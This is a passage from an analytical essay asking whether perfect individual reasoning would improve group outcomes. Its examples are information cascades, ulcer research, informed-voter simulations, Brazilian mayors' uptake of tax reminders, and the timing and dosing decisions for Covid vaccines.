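Rational people would notice the problem and want to show each other their draws. Nobody would lose by sharing them, because one person's correct guess doesn't reduce another's reward. Under Anderson and Holt's rules, people could show only their guesses, so changing the rules would do more good than improving anyone's reasoning. Outside the laboratory, sharing evidence can be harder. You can see that a restaurant is full without knowing why the diners chose it, and a company may want to hide what it knows from its competitors.

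Another solution is to have the first 21 people guess without hearing each other. Everyone after them could hear all 21 guesses and be right about 94% of the time. Independent guesses are therefore a public good, but the first 21 people would each be right only 67% of the time, when most of them could have got close to 80% by listening.

Real people may provide some of this good by accident. Huck and Oechssler (1999), in *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, tested whether people in herds were using Bayes' rule and found that "follow your own signal" explained their guesses much better. In the example above, a third person who stubbornly guesses B has a one in three chance of being right, instead of two in three. But if everyone expects people to follow their own draws, the stubborn guess gives everyone later in line another draw to learn from.

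### The independence thesis

Traders acting at random can allocate goods almost perfectly, and perfect reasoners can all settle on the wrong urn. Mayo-Wilson, Zollman and Danks argue in *The Independence Thesis* that rational individuals can form irrational groups and that irrational individuals can form rational ones. They set out four criteria for rational inquiry and prove that individuals can meet them when their group does not, and vice versa. Advice that is good for one scientist may therefore be bad for science as a whole.

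The proof shows what can happen, but not how often. Tall people are usually heavier than short people, even though some weigh very little. Similarly, better reasoners may usually form better groups, as they did in the repeated prisoner's dilemmas at Warwick.

Rich and Liu (2024), in *The Independence Thesis in Practice*, are sceptical of real-world examples of irrational people forming rational groups. They suggest treating information cascades as a problem of cooperation, in which someone who sticks to their own draw could be doing the group a favour rather than making a mistake. That person would be generous as well as rational, since the experimenters paid people only for their own guesses.

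### Stomach ulcers and the cost of agreeing too soon

Medical researchers may also have herded, over the cause of stomach ulcers. In the first half of the twentieth century, they had two main explanations, acid and bacteria. In 1954 a large study by Palmer produced strong evidence against bacteria as a cause, and almost everyone then rejected the idea. A Greek doctor, Lykoudis, treated ulcers with antibiotics anyway and was fined for it. In 1983 Robin Warren and Barry Marshall reported finding bacteria in the stomachs of people with gastritis, an inflammation of the stomach lining. They had trouble getting a hearing at first, and a conference that accepted 90% of submissions turned them down. Bacteria turned out to be a major cause of ulcers.

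The philosopher Kevin Zollman (2025) studies network epistemology, or how the structure of social networks affects what people believe. He has argued that medicine might have found the cause of ulcers sooner if news of Palmer's results had spread more slowly, or if each theory had kept a few dogmatic supporters.

In Zollman's models, researchers keep testing whichever option currently looks better, and they learn from the results of colleagues they are in touch with. If everyone sees every result, early bad luck can turn them all against the better option, and then nobody collects the evidence that would correct the mistake.

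For example, suppose an old treatment cures half of patients and a new one cures 60%, and doctors abandon the new treatment if it cures fewer than half of the patients they try it on. If ten doctors treat one patient each and pool their results, there is a 17% chance that they will all abandon it. If they work in two separate groups of five, each group has a 32% chance of abandoning it, but the chance that both do is only 10%. As long as one group keeps using it, the other can learn from that group later. However, agreement is slower, because 43% of the time one group will abandon the better treatment while the other keeps it.

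*In Epistemic Networks, is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner, 2016) found that communicating less helps only under particular settings of Zollman's models, and concluded that reducing communication is "a robustly poor recommendation". The example with the doctors suggests one reason. If the doctors pooled results from a hundred patients instead of ten, the chance that they would all wrongly abandon the new treatment would fall from 17% to under 2%, so keeping them apart could prevent very few mistakes.

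The history of ulcers may not fit Zollman's explanation well either. Historians have questioned whether Palmer's study was the turning point, since researchers may have largely given up on bacteria as a cause before 1954. If so, sharing Palmer's results more slowly would have made little difference.

Even where Zollman's effect is real, rational scientists could still share every result and pay a few people to keep testing the unpopular theory. Without that money, each researcher may prefer the theory that looks most promising and leave the less promising ones to others. AI tools could make this worse by narrowing the range of topics that scientists study.

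But Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, point out that the things that keep scientists working on different theories can also delay agreement on a successful one. Someone has to decide when to stop funding the unpopular theory, and until the evidence comes in, even a perfectly rational funder can't be sure whether it is right, as the bacterial theory of ulcers was, or wrong.

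## Elections with fully informed voters, and officials shown the evidence

Voters have much less reason to study the evidence than someone who funds research on ulcers, and a perfectly rational voter may choose to stay ignorant, which economists call rational ignorance. Suppose your vote has a one in 60 million chance of deciding a national election, and you would be $10,000 better off if the better candidate won. A vote for that candidate is then worth $10,000 ÷ 60,000,000 to you on average, or about a sixtieth of a cent. The time you would spend reading the candidates' tax plans is worth far more than that.

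Voting is worth much more if you care about other people. Suppose the better candidate would make each of 300 million people $1,000 better off. The total benefit would be $300 billion, so a one in 60 million chance of bringing it about is worth $5,000. *Voting as a Rational Choice* (Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan, 2007) argues that concern for others can make it rational for a typical person to vote even in a very large election. Naked Capitalism's *Voting is Rational After All* (2008) explains that the value of voting stays about the same in a country ten times the size, because your vote is about a tenth as likely to decide the result but ten times as many people would benefit. Voting also becomes more valuable when other people stay at home, because a tie is more likely, and this keeps turnout from collapsing.

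Voting well takes more effort than just voting. Suppose several evenings of reading would raise your chance of picking the better candidate from 60% to 70%. By the same calculation, that is worth a tenth of $5,000, or $500, to the country as a whole. Someone who cares about strangers as much as about themselves should do the reading. Someone who values a stranger's dollar at one cent would put the benefit at about $5, and probably shouldn't. Both reason perfectly but choose differently because they want different things. An informed vote is a public good, like an independent guess about the urns, so perfect reasoners wouldn't necessarily be well-informed voters.

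### How people would vote if they knew more

In *Uninformed votes* (1996), the political scientist Larry Bartels estimated the effect of ignorance on voting, using surveys from the six American presidential elections from 1972 to 1992. He compared well-informed voters with less informed voters from similar social backgrounds, and used the differences to predict how everyone would have voted with full information.

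Suppose that 70% of the best-informed retired union members vote Democratic, but only 55% of the worst-informed do. The method assumes that 70% of the second group would also have voted Democratic if they had known as much as the first. Repeating this for every kind of voter and adding up the results gives an imaginary election in which everybody is well informed.

Bartels reports in *The Irrational Electorate* that people's actual choices fell about halfway between their predicted fully informed choices and a coin flip. For example, someone with an 80% chance of voting Democratic when fully informed would actually have a 65% chance. Vote totals differed much less, because many of the individual differences cancelled out. On average, the actual popular vote differed from the predicted informed vote by three percentage points. Incumbents did substantially better than they would have with informed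 voters, and Democrats did slightly better.

A three-point shift in vote share is modest, but it can change who governs. In a two-candidate race, every point one candidate loses goes to the other, so the shift can overturn a lead of almost six points.

Scott Althaus, another political scientist, applied a similar method to opinions about policy, using American surveys from 1988 and 1992. According to a passage quoted in Overcoming Bias' *Opinions of the Politically Informed*, a fully informed public would be more willing to get involved abroad but slightly less willing to use military force. It would be more progressive on many social questions but would more often prefer free markets to government intervention, so information didn't consistently move opinion towards one party.

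Researchers have since simulated informed electorates in many other countries. *Why information matters in politics* simulated six Swedish elections and found that informed voters would probably have changed the outcome of two. Arnold's *The electoral consequences of voter ignorance* studied 27 democracies and concluded that better-informed voters would have changed the make-up of many governments. *As we like it* (2021) estimated that support for leaving the EU in Britain's 2016 referendum would have been 7 to 10 points lower if voters had been better informed. Leave won with 51.9%, so a drop of that size would have reversed the result.

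These estimates all have the same weakness. People who follow politics may differ from their neighbours in personality or values, and a survey that records only things like age, income and religion won't capture these differences. If retired union members who read the news were already more left-wing before they started reading, giving newspapers to the rest wouldn't make them vote the same way.

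The type of information matters too. Fowler and Margolis (2014) found that telling Americans where the parties stand could raise support for the Democrats by as much as 15 percent, because people with progressive views were less likely to know the parties' positions. Bartels, by contrast, found that ignorance slightly helped the Democrats. Both could be right, since knowing the parties' positions is only part of being well informed, but together they make it hard to say which party would gain from an informed electorate.

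Experiments avoid the problem of comparing different kinds of people. During Britain's 2024 general election, Germann, Cioroianu and colleagues studied voting advice applications, which are websites that compare a user's opinions with the parties' positions. Using one lastingly improved people's knowledge of how close their views were to each party's, and moved their preferences towards the parties it recommended. These sites need no advanced AI, and they cut the time it takes to become informed from several evenings to a few minutes.

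Before the 2016 Brexit referendum, Jha (2026) randomly assigned some British citizens to hold and trade British, European and American financial assets for six weeks. This made them more willing to vote to remain in the EU. According to Jha, trading encouraged people to learn about the benefits of economic ties between countries. But the assets also gave them a small personal stake in the European economy, so some of the effect may have come from incentives rather than knowledge.

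### When mistakes cancel out

The French mathematician Condorcet proved in 1785 that a majority can be much more likely to choose correctly than any one of its voters. Suppose each voter has a 51% chance of picking the better of two candidates and chooses independently. The majority will then be right 58% of the time with 101 voters, 74% of the time with 1,001, and 98% of the time with 10,001. With millions of voters, the better candidate is practically certain to win.

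A similar thing happens if a few voters know a lot and the rest know nothing. Suppose 100,000 of a million voters know which candidate is better, and the other 900,000 flip coins. The coin-flippers split almost evenly, so the better candidate wins with about 55% of the vote. If this is how elections work, better reasoning would improve individual votes without changing many results.

But the theorem, known as Condorcet's jury theorem, requires mistakes to be independent. A secret ballot helps, because voters can't copy one another's votes as people copied guesses about the urns. They still watch the same advertisements and believe the same rumours, and Bartels thinks this is why the errors in his six elections didn't fully cancel. In the example, a small shared mistake would change the result. If a misleading advertisement led 56% of the 900,000 uninformed voters to choose the worse candidate,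 that candidate would get 504,000 votes and win.

The economist Bryan Caplan argues in *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007) that mistakes about economics run in one direction. In his view, most people underestimate the benefits of markets and of trade with foreigners. A politician can therefore win by promising tariffs that leave most voters poorer, and adding more voters with the same bias makes the wrong result more certain.

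Caplan judges the public's beliefs against those of economists, who could have biases of their own. Althaus instead compared informed members of the public with uninformed ones, and also found that the informed were friendlier to markets. In *Erikson, Althaus, and Why I'm Grateful to be in Econ*, on Bet On It, Caplan calls these results highly compatible with his own. The political scientist Robert Erikson was unconvinced, and pointed out that Althaus's informed public wanted fewer government services but also supported higher taxes. Someone who knows the size of the government's deficit might want both, but the result does mean that information didn't simply make people more like free-market economists.

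Caplan also argues that the bias persists because one vote hardly ever decides an election, so a voter can believe something comforting and false about trade and be almost no worse off for it. Perfectly rational people wouldn't do this. If they knew little about tariffs, they would recognize that, and might follow the advice of people who had studied the subject or leave the decision to better-informed voters.

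Rational people would therefore still be ignorant of many things but would lose much of their bias. A misleading report could still fool all of them. Otherwise, their mistakes would be more like Condorcet's coin flips, so a largely ignorant electorate could choose almost as well as a fully informed one. If Caplan is right about how one-sided people's mistakes are now, this is a reason to expect more from rationality than the LessWrong commenter did.

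### What the simulations leave out

The simulations change what voters know but not how well they reason, and informed people can reason badly. Bartels describes a 1988 survey in which most strong Democrats said that inflation had got worse under Ronald Reagan, a Republican, when it had fallen from 13.5% to 4.1%. In 1996, most Republicans said that the budget deficit had grown under Bill Clinton, a Democrat, when it had shrunk from $255 billion to $22 billion. Mistakes like these are often most common among people who know a lot about politics in general. A simulation that makes everyone resemble the best-informed voters would therefore copy some of their biases.

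Voters may not need much knowledge if they have good shortcuts. *Is Voter Competence Good for Voters* (2023) describes a long debate about whether people can rely on shortcuts such as party labels, endorsements, and whether their own lives have improved. A rationally ignorant person would want such shortcuts, but they work only if people use them sensibly.

Voters judge presidents largely on the economy in the election year and mostly ignore the years before it, whereas a perfect reasoner would count all four years. Incomes have tended to grow faster in election years under Republicans, and Bartels estimates that voters' focus on those years helped Republicans enough to have decided the elections of 1952, 1968 and 2000. Voters in the 1930s also seem to have rewarded whichever party was in power when the Depression eased, whether that was Roosevelt's Democrats, the British Conservatives, the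 Swedish Social Democrats or a new party in Alberta led by a radio preacher. These parties are unlikely to have all found the right economic policy.

The simulations also hold the candidates fixed. If everyone learned that a popular tariff cost far more than it was worth, both parties would probably drop it. Each might still get about half the vote, so vote shares would barely change even though policy had improved a great deal. Three points could therefore be a serious underestimate of what informed voters would achieve.

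Politicians' responses to better-informed voters could also make things worse. A new mayor may work hard to convince voters that she is competent. If voters could already tell how competent she was, she would have less to prove and might not work as hard. Rational voters would try to reward effort as well as ability, but they can't always tell the two apart.

### Brazilian mayors and tax reminders

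Officials have more reason than voters to learn which policies work, because their decisions directly affect what happens. In *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort, Moreira and colleagues tested whether research changes what Brazilian mayors believe and do.

In the first of two experiments, 764 local officials, most of them mayors, estimated how much a programme for young children would raise test scores in their own town. They could then give up tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States in exchange for seeing the result of a study from another country. On average they gave up tickets worth about $36. After seeing a result, they moved their estimates about a third of the way towards it, and on average they took bad news as seriously as good news.

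The officials weren't perfect reasoners, however. A study from Colombia had almost 11 times as many participants as one from Jamaica. If a study's reliability depended only on its sample size, an ideal reasoner would have given the Colombian result almost 11 times as much weight, relative to what they already believed. The officials gave it only 1.8 times as much. About 28% of them didn't change their estimates, although they could answer only in round numbers, which would have hidden small changes.

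The second experiment tested whether information changes policy as well as beliefs. Hjort and colleagues chose tax reminder letters, a cheap policy that mayors had good reason to want. In one trial in Peru, a simple reminder had raised the number of people who paid by 10%, and mentioning that most people pay on time had doubled the effect. At a 2016 convention for newly elected mayors, the researchers randomly invited 881 mayors to a 45-minute session on this research and left 937 uninvited as a control group. About 38% of the invited mayors came.

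Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who didn't know which mayors had been invited phoned the towns. In the control group, 32% of towns were sending reminders. Attending the session raised this by about 10 percentage points, though the plausible range runs from roughly zero to 21. The mayors and their tax officials gave similar answers, which makes it less likely that the mayors were telling the researchers what they wanted to hear.

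One short talk may have increased the use of a proven policy by a third, which supports the view that better beliefs lead to better policy. But most of the possible improvement did not happen. If the mayors who attended would otherwise have resembled the control group, about 58% of them still sent no reminders after learning that reminders worked.

### Which improvements American cities kept

An official can know that something works and still not do it. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) covers 30 American cities that ran 73 randomised trials between 2015 and 2019. The cities worked with the Behavioural Insights Team, a British organisation that helps governments test small changes to letters, emails and other messages. One trial compared a city's usual letter about unpaid traffic fines with a simpler version.

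The changes should have been easy for the cities to adopt, because they were cheap, city employees had helped to design them, and lawyers and other officials had approved them before the trials. On average the new messages raised the share of people who did what the city wanted, such as paying a bill, from about 15% to 17%. Beginning in 2021, the researchers asked every department involved what it had sent since its trials. The cities had kept a tested improvement after only 20 of the 73 trials, or 27%. The table shows how this rate varied.

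| Type of trial | Share in which the city kept a new version |
|---|---|
| Statistically significant improvement | 30% |
| Improvement, but not statistically significant | 25% |
| No improvement, or a worse result | 25% |
| An employee who worked on the trial was still there | 33% |
| Those employees had all left | 19% |
| The trial changed a message the city already sent | 67% |
| The trial introduced a new message | 12% |

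The strength of the evidence made little difference. The biggest factor was whether the city had been sending a similar message before the trial. This made a difference of 55 percentage points, but the researchers, government workers and others whom DellaVigna and colleagues asked to predict the results expected only 11.

Postage doesn't explain the gap, which was almost identical for emails and other online messages. Differences in how well cities were run don't seem to explain it either, because the gap remained when the researchers compared trials within the same city. Forgetting isn't a good explanation, since 14 of the 15 employees who mentioned the result of their trial years later remembered it correctly.

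DellaVigna and colleagues blame organisational inertia. If a city already sends a letter every year, somebody has the job of sending it and can easily change the wording. Somebody has to take on the job of sending a new letter, and when nobody does, the city goes back to sending nothing. This accounts for all the new messages that cities failed to keep. Cities did respond to evidence where a letter already existed, keeping a new version after nine of the ten trials with a statistically significant improvement but after only five of the other eleven. These numbers are small, but they suggest that evidence matters when it is easy to act on.

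Because of this inertia, the cities missed most of the trials' potential benefit. If they had kept every version that helped, and the effects had lasted, the trials would have improved results by an average of 2.7 percentage points. The versions they actually kept improved results by 0.9 points. The cities could therefore have tripled their gains with knowledge they already had, without any AI. The estimate doesn't account for staff time, though, so some of the missing benefit may not have been worth the effort.

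The officials in these cities may all have reasoned well. In a follow-up survey, city employees said the most helpful change would be for their leaders to make adoption a priority. They rated stronger evidence and reminders as the least helpful. One wrote that if managers don't expect employees to act on evaluations, "it falls off their priority list". An employee who does what the manager rewards is acting rationally, as is a drug regulator who avoids the mistakes that attract the most blame. Making such people reason perfectly would change little unless it also changed what their leaders rewarded.

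Voters could in principle reward leaders for this, but hardly anyone will check whether their city still sends its best reminder letter, for the same reason they don't read tax plans. Some leaders may do it without being rewarded. In Hjort and colleagues' experiment, mayors who couldn't run for re-election were about as likely to attend the session as those who could. They also seemed about as likely to start sending the letters, although there were too few of them to be sure.

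## Covid-19 vaccines: how much delay came from decisions

People died during the Covid-19 pandemic because decisions were slow, and researchers have tried to estimate how many. A new vaccine can take 10 to 20 years to discover, develop and approve, according to Hallett's *Module 4 Chair's Statement*, which accompanied the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's April 2026 report on vaccines. The first Covid vaccines took less than a year, without advanced AI. Critics think better decisions would have delivered them even sooner.

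### From the virus's sequence to mass supply

The American company Moderna made one of the first two mRNA vaccines, which carry genetic instructions for a piece of the virus. The body's cells make that piece, and the immune system learns to recognise it. Designing the vaccine therefore requires only the virus's genetic sequence, which Chinese scientists published on 11 January 2020.

| Dates | Days | What happened | Main cause of the time taken |
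|---|---|---|---|
| 11 to 13 January 2020 | 2 | Moderna and US government scientists chose the vaccine's sequence | Design |
| 13 January to 16 March | 63 | Moderna made and checked a first batch, and the first trial got permission to start | Manufacturing |
| 16 March to 27 July | 133 | Phase 1 and Phase 2 trials tested safety and dose | Safety follow-up |
| 27 July to 30 November | 126 | A Phase 3 trial compared the vaccine with a placebo in 30,000 people | Waiting for infections, and safety follow-up |
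| 30 November to 18 December | 18 | The FDA reviewed the results and authorised the vaccine | Regulatory review |
| 18 December to 29 March 2021 | 101 | Moderna supplied its first 100 million doses to the US government | Manufacturing |

Design took two of the 342 days before authorisation. A designer who needed no time at all would have saved a weekend.

Moderna could work this fast because other researchers had already done the hard part. They had spent decades on mRNA, often hoping to vaccinate against cancer, and had learned from related viruses which piece of the virus a vaccine should copy. More intelligence might have brought that work forward, and it might help more with a harder virus such as HIV, where the bottleneck is designing the vaccine. Whitty (2025), England's Chief Medical Officer, told the Inquiry in a witness statement that there is still no HIV vaccine, despite a massive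 scientific effort.

The trials were the longest steps in developing the Covid vaccines. In Phase 3, Moderna had to wait for enough participants to catch the virus in their ordinary lives. By 30 November, 185 people in the placebo group had fallen ill with Covid, compared with 11 in the vaccine group. The FDA had also asked for a median of two months of safety follow-up after the second injection. Moderna met both conditions in November, so removing only one would have saved little time.

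A good enough prediction could in principle have replaced some of this waiting. The level of certain antibodies in people's blood turned out to predict very well how much protection each vaccine gave, but researchers worked this out by comparing the results of finished trials. Someone much cleverer might have guessed the relationship in the spring of 2020, but regulators would have had no data to check the guess against.

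### What a month was worth

*Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson, Barnsley and colleagues, 2022) estimated that vaccines prevented 19.8 million deaths between December 2020 and December 2021. The estimate based only on officially reported Covid deaths was 14.4 million. Both figures assume that governments and the public would have behaved the same way without vaccines. Many countries would have kept stricter rules for longer, so the estimates are probably somewhat high.

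If the monthly benefit of vaccination grew steadily over the first year, a month's delay would have led to about 3 million more deaths. Suppose the benefit rose from one unit in the first month to twelve in the last, for a total of 78. If everything had happened a month later, it would have risen from zero to eleven, for a total of 66. The difference is twelve units, or about 15% of the 19.8 million deaths prevented. Dividing 19.8 million by twelve gives only 1.65 million, because it averages in the early months of 2021, when vaccines prevented few deaths because hardly anyone had received one. The delay would instead have removed a benefit as large as that of the best month.

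The real benefit didn't grow steadily either. Watson and colleagues found that it came at first mainly from India's Delta wave and later from rich countries that had relaxed their restrictions. Suppose a country gives a perfect vaccine to a tenth of its people every month from January, and a wave arrives that would kill 100,000 people if nobody were protected. If the wave comes in June, half the population is protected, and starting a month later would have meant 10,000 more deaths. If it comes in December, the delay makes no difference, because everyone is protected by then even with the later start.

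*Impacts of a delayed and slow-paced vaccination on cases and deaths* estimated that starting vaccination ten days earlier in Rio de Janeiro, and vaccinating about 25% faster, would have prevented about 15,000 deaths. Starting 30 days earlier would have prevented about 32,000. *Estimating the impact of implementation and timing of the COVID-19 vaccination programme* estimated that an earlier start across Brazil would have saved 47,000 lives among people over 60. The two estimates are hard to reconcile, since Rio has less than a tenth of Brazil's population, but both imply that starting earlier would have saved many lives.

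Approving a vaccine a month sooner also does less than moving the whole vaccination campaign a month earlier. If factories have made only a few million doses by then, only those few million injections can happen sooner.

### Infecting volunteers on purpose

In a challenge trial, researchers give volunteers a vaccine or a placebo and then deliberately infect them. Eyal, Lipsitch and Smith proposed this in March 2020 in *Human Challenge Studies to Accelerate Coronavirus Vaccine Licensure*. They thought about 100 healthy adults aged 20 to 45 might be enough to show whether a vaccine worked. Such a trial could take several months less than an ordinary Phase 3 trial and save thousands or conceivably millions of lives.

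Critics objected that doctors would have no reliable treatment for a volunteer who became seriously ill. *Progress and Pitfalls in the Quest for Effective SARS-CoV-2 (COVID-19) Vaccines* pointed out that volunteers in typhoid challenge trials, by contrast, can take antibiotics. Eyal and colleagues replied that the volunteers would be at low risk, would get excellent care, and might well catch the virus anyway. We also let people take risks for others when they fight fires or donate an organ.

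Evans (2020), in *Human Infection Challenge Studies*, raised the more practical objection that the risk to volunteers is justified only if people can expect a faster rollout to follow, not if one is merely possible.

That objection looks strong for the first vaccines. A trial with 100 volunteers gives little information about side effects, so Eyal and colleagues also wanted a safety study with at least 3,000 vaccinated people. If Moderna had started one on 27 July and given all the first injections within two weeks, the second injections would have finished around 7 September. Two months of follow-up would then have ended around 7 November, only about three weeks before Moderna actually applied for authorisation. If the FDA had accepted one month of follow-up, Moderna could have applied nearly eight weeks earlier than it did.

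Setting up a challenge trial also took far longer than its supporters had hoped. Eyal and colleagues expected the preparatory studies to take several weeks. In early 2020, the British government commissioned a group to build the capability to run such trials, according to *Proceedings of the inaugural symposium on dengue human challenge studies*. But *Leishmaniac Quest for Developing a Novel Vaccine Platform* dates the start of the first study to March 2021, three months after Britain had begun mass vaccination. More urgency might have shortened the setup, but it would have had to cut the time by most of a year.

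Organising ordinary trials well may have achieved more. Whitty's office worried that hospitals would run many small studies that competed for patients and proved nothing, so it helped concentrate effort on a few priorities. By June 2020 Britain's RECOVERY trial had shown that dexamethasone, a cheap existing drug, reduced deaths among hospital patients. Hallett cites an estimate that the drug had saved 22,000 lives in the UK and a million worldwide by March 2021.

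### Building factories before the results

Companies don't usually expand production until they know a vaccine works and a regulator has approved it. Manheim and Foster (2021) note in *Option-based guarantees to accelerate urgent, high-risk vaccines* that waiting makes commercial sense but leads to more deaths.

Vaccine makers' interests diverged from the public's. In 2021, the economist Juan Camilo Castillo and colleagues estimated that an additional course of vaccine was worth $500 to $1,000 to society, while its maker received only $6 to $40. They also estimated that speeding up mass vaccination by a month was worth at least $500 billion. *Testing fractional doses of COVID-19 vaccines* (Więcek, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) summarises these results.

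Suppose a factory costs $1 billion and can make 100 million courses of a vaccine that has only a one in five chance of working. At $20 a course, the company can expect $400 million in sales, so it shouldn't build yet. If each course is worth $500 to society, the expected benefit is $10 billion, so a government should pay for the factory. Even if the government built ten factories and used only one, the benefit would far exceed the cost.

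The American government did much of this through Operation Warp Speed, which funded vaccines and their production before the trials had finished. Więcek and colleagues roughly estimate that speeding up American vaccination by less than a day would have been enough for the programme to pay for itself. The risk of wasting money on failed vaccines was therefore a poor reason for governments to spend less.

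A better reason for doubt is that money can't immediately produce trained staff or scarce ingredients. The figure of $500 billion a month is also rough. It matches the monthly average of the International Monetary Fund's forecast of $12 trillion in lost output over two years, so it assumes that mass vaccination would have ended those losses. Even if the true figure were a tenth of that, more factories would still have been well worth their cost.

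Poorer countries had less money to spend in advance. COVAX, the international scheme that bought vaccines for them, needed $6.4 billion before the end of 2020 for manufacturing and related preparations. *International Collaboration to Ensure Equitable Access to Vaccines for COVID‐19* reports that it didn't get that money. Watson and colleagues estimate that about 600,000 more people would have survived if every country had fully vaccinated 40% of its population by the end of 2021, the World Health Organization's target. Poorer countries were also held back because rich countries had bought much of the supply and some people refused vaccination. A rich country's government could fully understand all this and still buy vaccines for its own voters first.

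### Delaying second doses

At the end of December 2020, Britain had authorised two vaccines but had too few doses, and a new variant was spreading fast. Its chief medical officers decided to give second doses up to 12 weeks after the first, instead of three or four, so that more people could have a first dose.

Suppose a clinic has 2,000 doses, and two doses protect 95% of people. Giving two doses each to 1,000 people protects 950 of them. In a letter to doctors, the medical officers assumed that one dose would protect at least 70% in most cases. At 70%, giving one dose each to 2,000 people protects 1,400. Delaying second doses therefore protects more people in the short term as long as one dose works more than half as well as two. *Serological responses and vaccine effectiveness for extended COVID-19 vaccine schedules in England* reports that early trial data had suggested nearly 90% protection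 within three weeks of the first Pfizer dose. Even if the true figure had been much lower, delaying second doses would still have protected more people in the short term.

Pfizer understood the argument but wouldn't endorse the change, probably in part because it had no data on a longer gap between doses. The FDA rejected the idea for the United States. Its officials said nobody could conclude anything definitive about the strength or duration of protection from one dose, according to Drug Topics' *FDA warns against changes to authorized dosing schedules of COVID-19 vaccines* (2021).

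The longer gap between doses seems to have saved lives. *The impacts of SARS-CoV-2 vaccine dose separation and targeting* (Keeling, Moore and colleagues, 2023) estimated that a three-week gap would have led to 4,600 more deaths in England by September 2021, or 7,400 more after allowing for the weaker antibody response that a short gap produces. The model puts actual deaths at about 61,200, so a three-week gap would have raised them by roughly 8% to 12%.

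These numbers are uncertain. Keeling and colleagues assumed that the government would have lifted restrictions on the same dates even if more people were dying. Their total deaths for each scenario imply larger gains, of 8,100 and 13,700. But *Efficacy and Safety of COVID-19 Vaccines* quotes an estimate of 0.41 deaths avoided per 10,000 people, which would mean only about 2,300 deaths avoided in England.

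Delaying the second dose isn't always right. *Importance of vaccine action and availability and epidemic severity* modelled the Czech epidemic and found that a longer gap was better if the epidemic was severe, doses were scarce and the vaccine mainly prevented serious illness. The original gap was better if the epidemic was mild, doses were plentiful and the vaccine mainly prevented infection. At the end of 2020, Britain clearly had a severe epidemic and scarce doses, two of the three conditions for a longer gap. It could also revise the gap later, and in May 2021 it shortened it to eight weeks because of the Delta variant.

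### Giving smaller doses

On 3 January 2021, Moncef Slaoui, the chief scientific adviser to Operation Warp Speed, also suggested stretching supplies by giving half-doses. According to the Federal Laboratory Consortium's *FDA pushes back on suggestion to alter COVID-19 vaccine dosing*, he said that half-doses gave people aged 18 to 55 the same immune response as full doses. The FDA replied the next day that such changes were premature.

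Więcek and colleagues modelled the effect of half-doses where supply limits the speed of vaccination. If half-doses worked as well as full doses, deaths would fall by 22% to 47%, depending on how fast the virus spread. Even if halving the dose cut antibodies to a fifth of their normal level, and efficacy from 95% to 76%, deaths would fall by 13% to 22%. But if the full dose were only 70% effective, the same loss of antibodies would raise deaths by 5% to 26%. The estimates rely on antibody levels to predict protection, because almost nobody had directly tested how well smaller doses prevented disease.

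Later trials measured immune response but still not protection against disease. *Safety and immunogenicity of fractional COVID-19 vaccine doses in Nigerian adults* found similar responses to full, half and quarter doses, but 68% of participants already had antibodies when they joined. A Dutch trial avoided that problem by recruiting people who had never had Covid. *Immunogenicity and reactogenicity of intradermal mRNA-1273 SARS-CoV-2 vaccination* reports that a fifth of Moderna's dose, injected into the skin, did not meet the trial's standard for being as good as a full dose.

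However, average antibody levels in the Dutch trial were about 70% of those after a full dose. In Więcek and colleagues' model, even a fall to 40% of the full-dose level reduces efficacy only from 95% to 87%. If the model is right, a dose that failed the test could have protected people almost as well, and the same supply could have covered five times as many of them. The trial tested whether the smaller dose was as good for the person receiving it, but during a shortage the effect on people who would otherwise get nothing matters just as much.

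Smaller doses would have helped the United States less in early January 2021, when millions of delivered doses were still in freezers and the country had given only 4.5 million first doses against a goal of 20 million. A smaller dose saves vaccine but still takes an appointment, whereas postponing a second dose saves both. Smaller doses would have been most useful in poorer countries later that year, but vaccine makers had little reason to test them because each vial would serve more people and might bring in less money per person.

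### Why regulators wait

Drug regulators became cautious after a series of disasters. In 1937 an American company sold a medicine dissolved in a poisonous liquid, and more than 100 people died. The next year Congress required companies to show that new drugs were safe. In 1955 Cutter Laboratories accidentally sold polio vaccine that contained live virus, which paralysed about 200 people and killed ten. Thalidomide, which doctors in many countries gave to pregnant women for nausea, caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 babies. The United States largely avoided this because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, kept demanding better evidence of safety.

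In 1962 Congress added the effectiveness requirement, which, according to Econlib, is to blame for slow approvals. That requirement wouldn't have stopped thalidomide, because the drug did relieve nausea. The LessWrong commenter was right that the rules came after many deaths, but some of them went well beyond preventing a repeat.

Doctors can often identify the people a drug harms, and the public can find out who approved it, but someone who dies the week before a vaccine arrives looks like a victim of the virus rather than of the delay. In 1976 the American government vaccinated about 45 million people against a swine flu pandemic that never came. Some of them developed a paralysing illness, and the head of the Centers for Disease Control lost his job.

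Suppose that approving a vaccine a month early has a 95% chance of saving 10,000 lives and a 5% chance of killing 1,000 people. On average, early approval saves 9,500 lives and kills 50 people, so it is clearly better for the public. But suppose people blame the official who decides for every death the vaccine causes and for only one in 500 of the deaths that waiting causes. The official can then expect blame for 50 deaths by approving early and for 19 by waiting, so an official who wants to avoid blame reasons correctly in choosing to wait.

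The speed of the Covid reviews supports this explanation. The FDA reviewed Moderna's vaccine in 18 days, when it normally takes many months to review a new product. News programmes were reporting the death toll every day, so the public could see the harm from waiting, which it usually can't.

Some caution also makes sense for an official who cares only about lives. A harmful vaccine could make people refuse good ones, and Hallett found that distrust of authority had already reduced uptake in some communities. But a longer trial is a poor way to find rare harms. The AstraZeneca vaccine caused very rare blood clots, particularly in people under 40. If a side effect affects one person in 100,000, a trial that vaccinates 15,000 people has only a 14% chance of including even one case. Careful monitoring after rollout is much more likely to find it.

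Incentives don't excuse every decision. The FDA (2021) told doctors to keep to the authorised schedule until manufacturers had data to support a change. But keeping the short gap between doses was a decision too, and it left some people with no protection while others got their second dose. If the aim was to save the most lives, the FDA needed to compare its best estimates for each option, even without a definitive answer. British officials had much the same evidence and made that comparison.

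If everyone reasoned perfectly, the public would also count the deaths caused by waiting, so officials would have less reason to delay. This would probably help most in a pandemic, when everyone is paying attention, because few voters would find it worth their time to work out who had died waiting for an ordinary drug. Governments can also make a quick approval easier to defend by supporting the few people it harms. Hallett found that Britain's payment scheme for people injured by vaccines doesn't support them well enough and needs reform.

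## The twelve years it took to approve a bone-density measure

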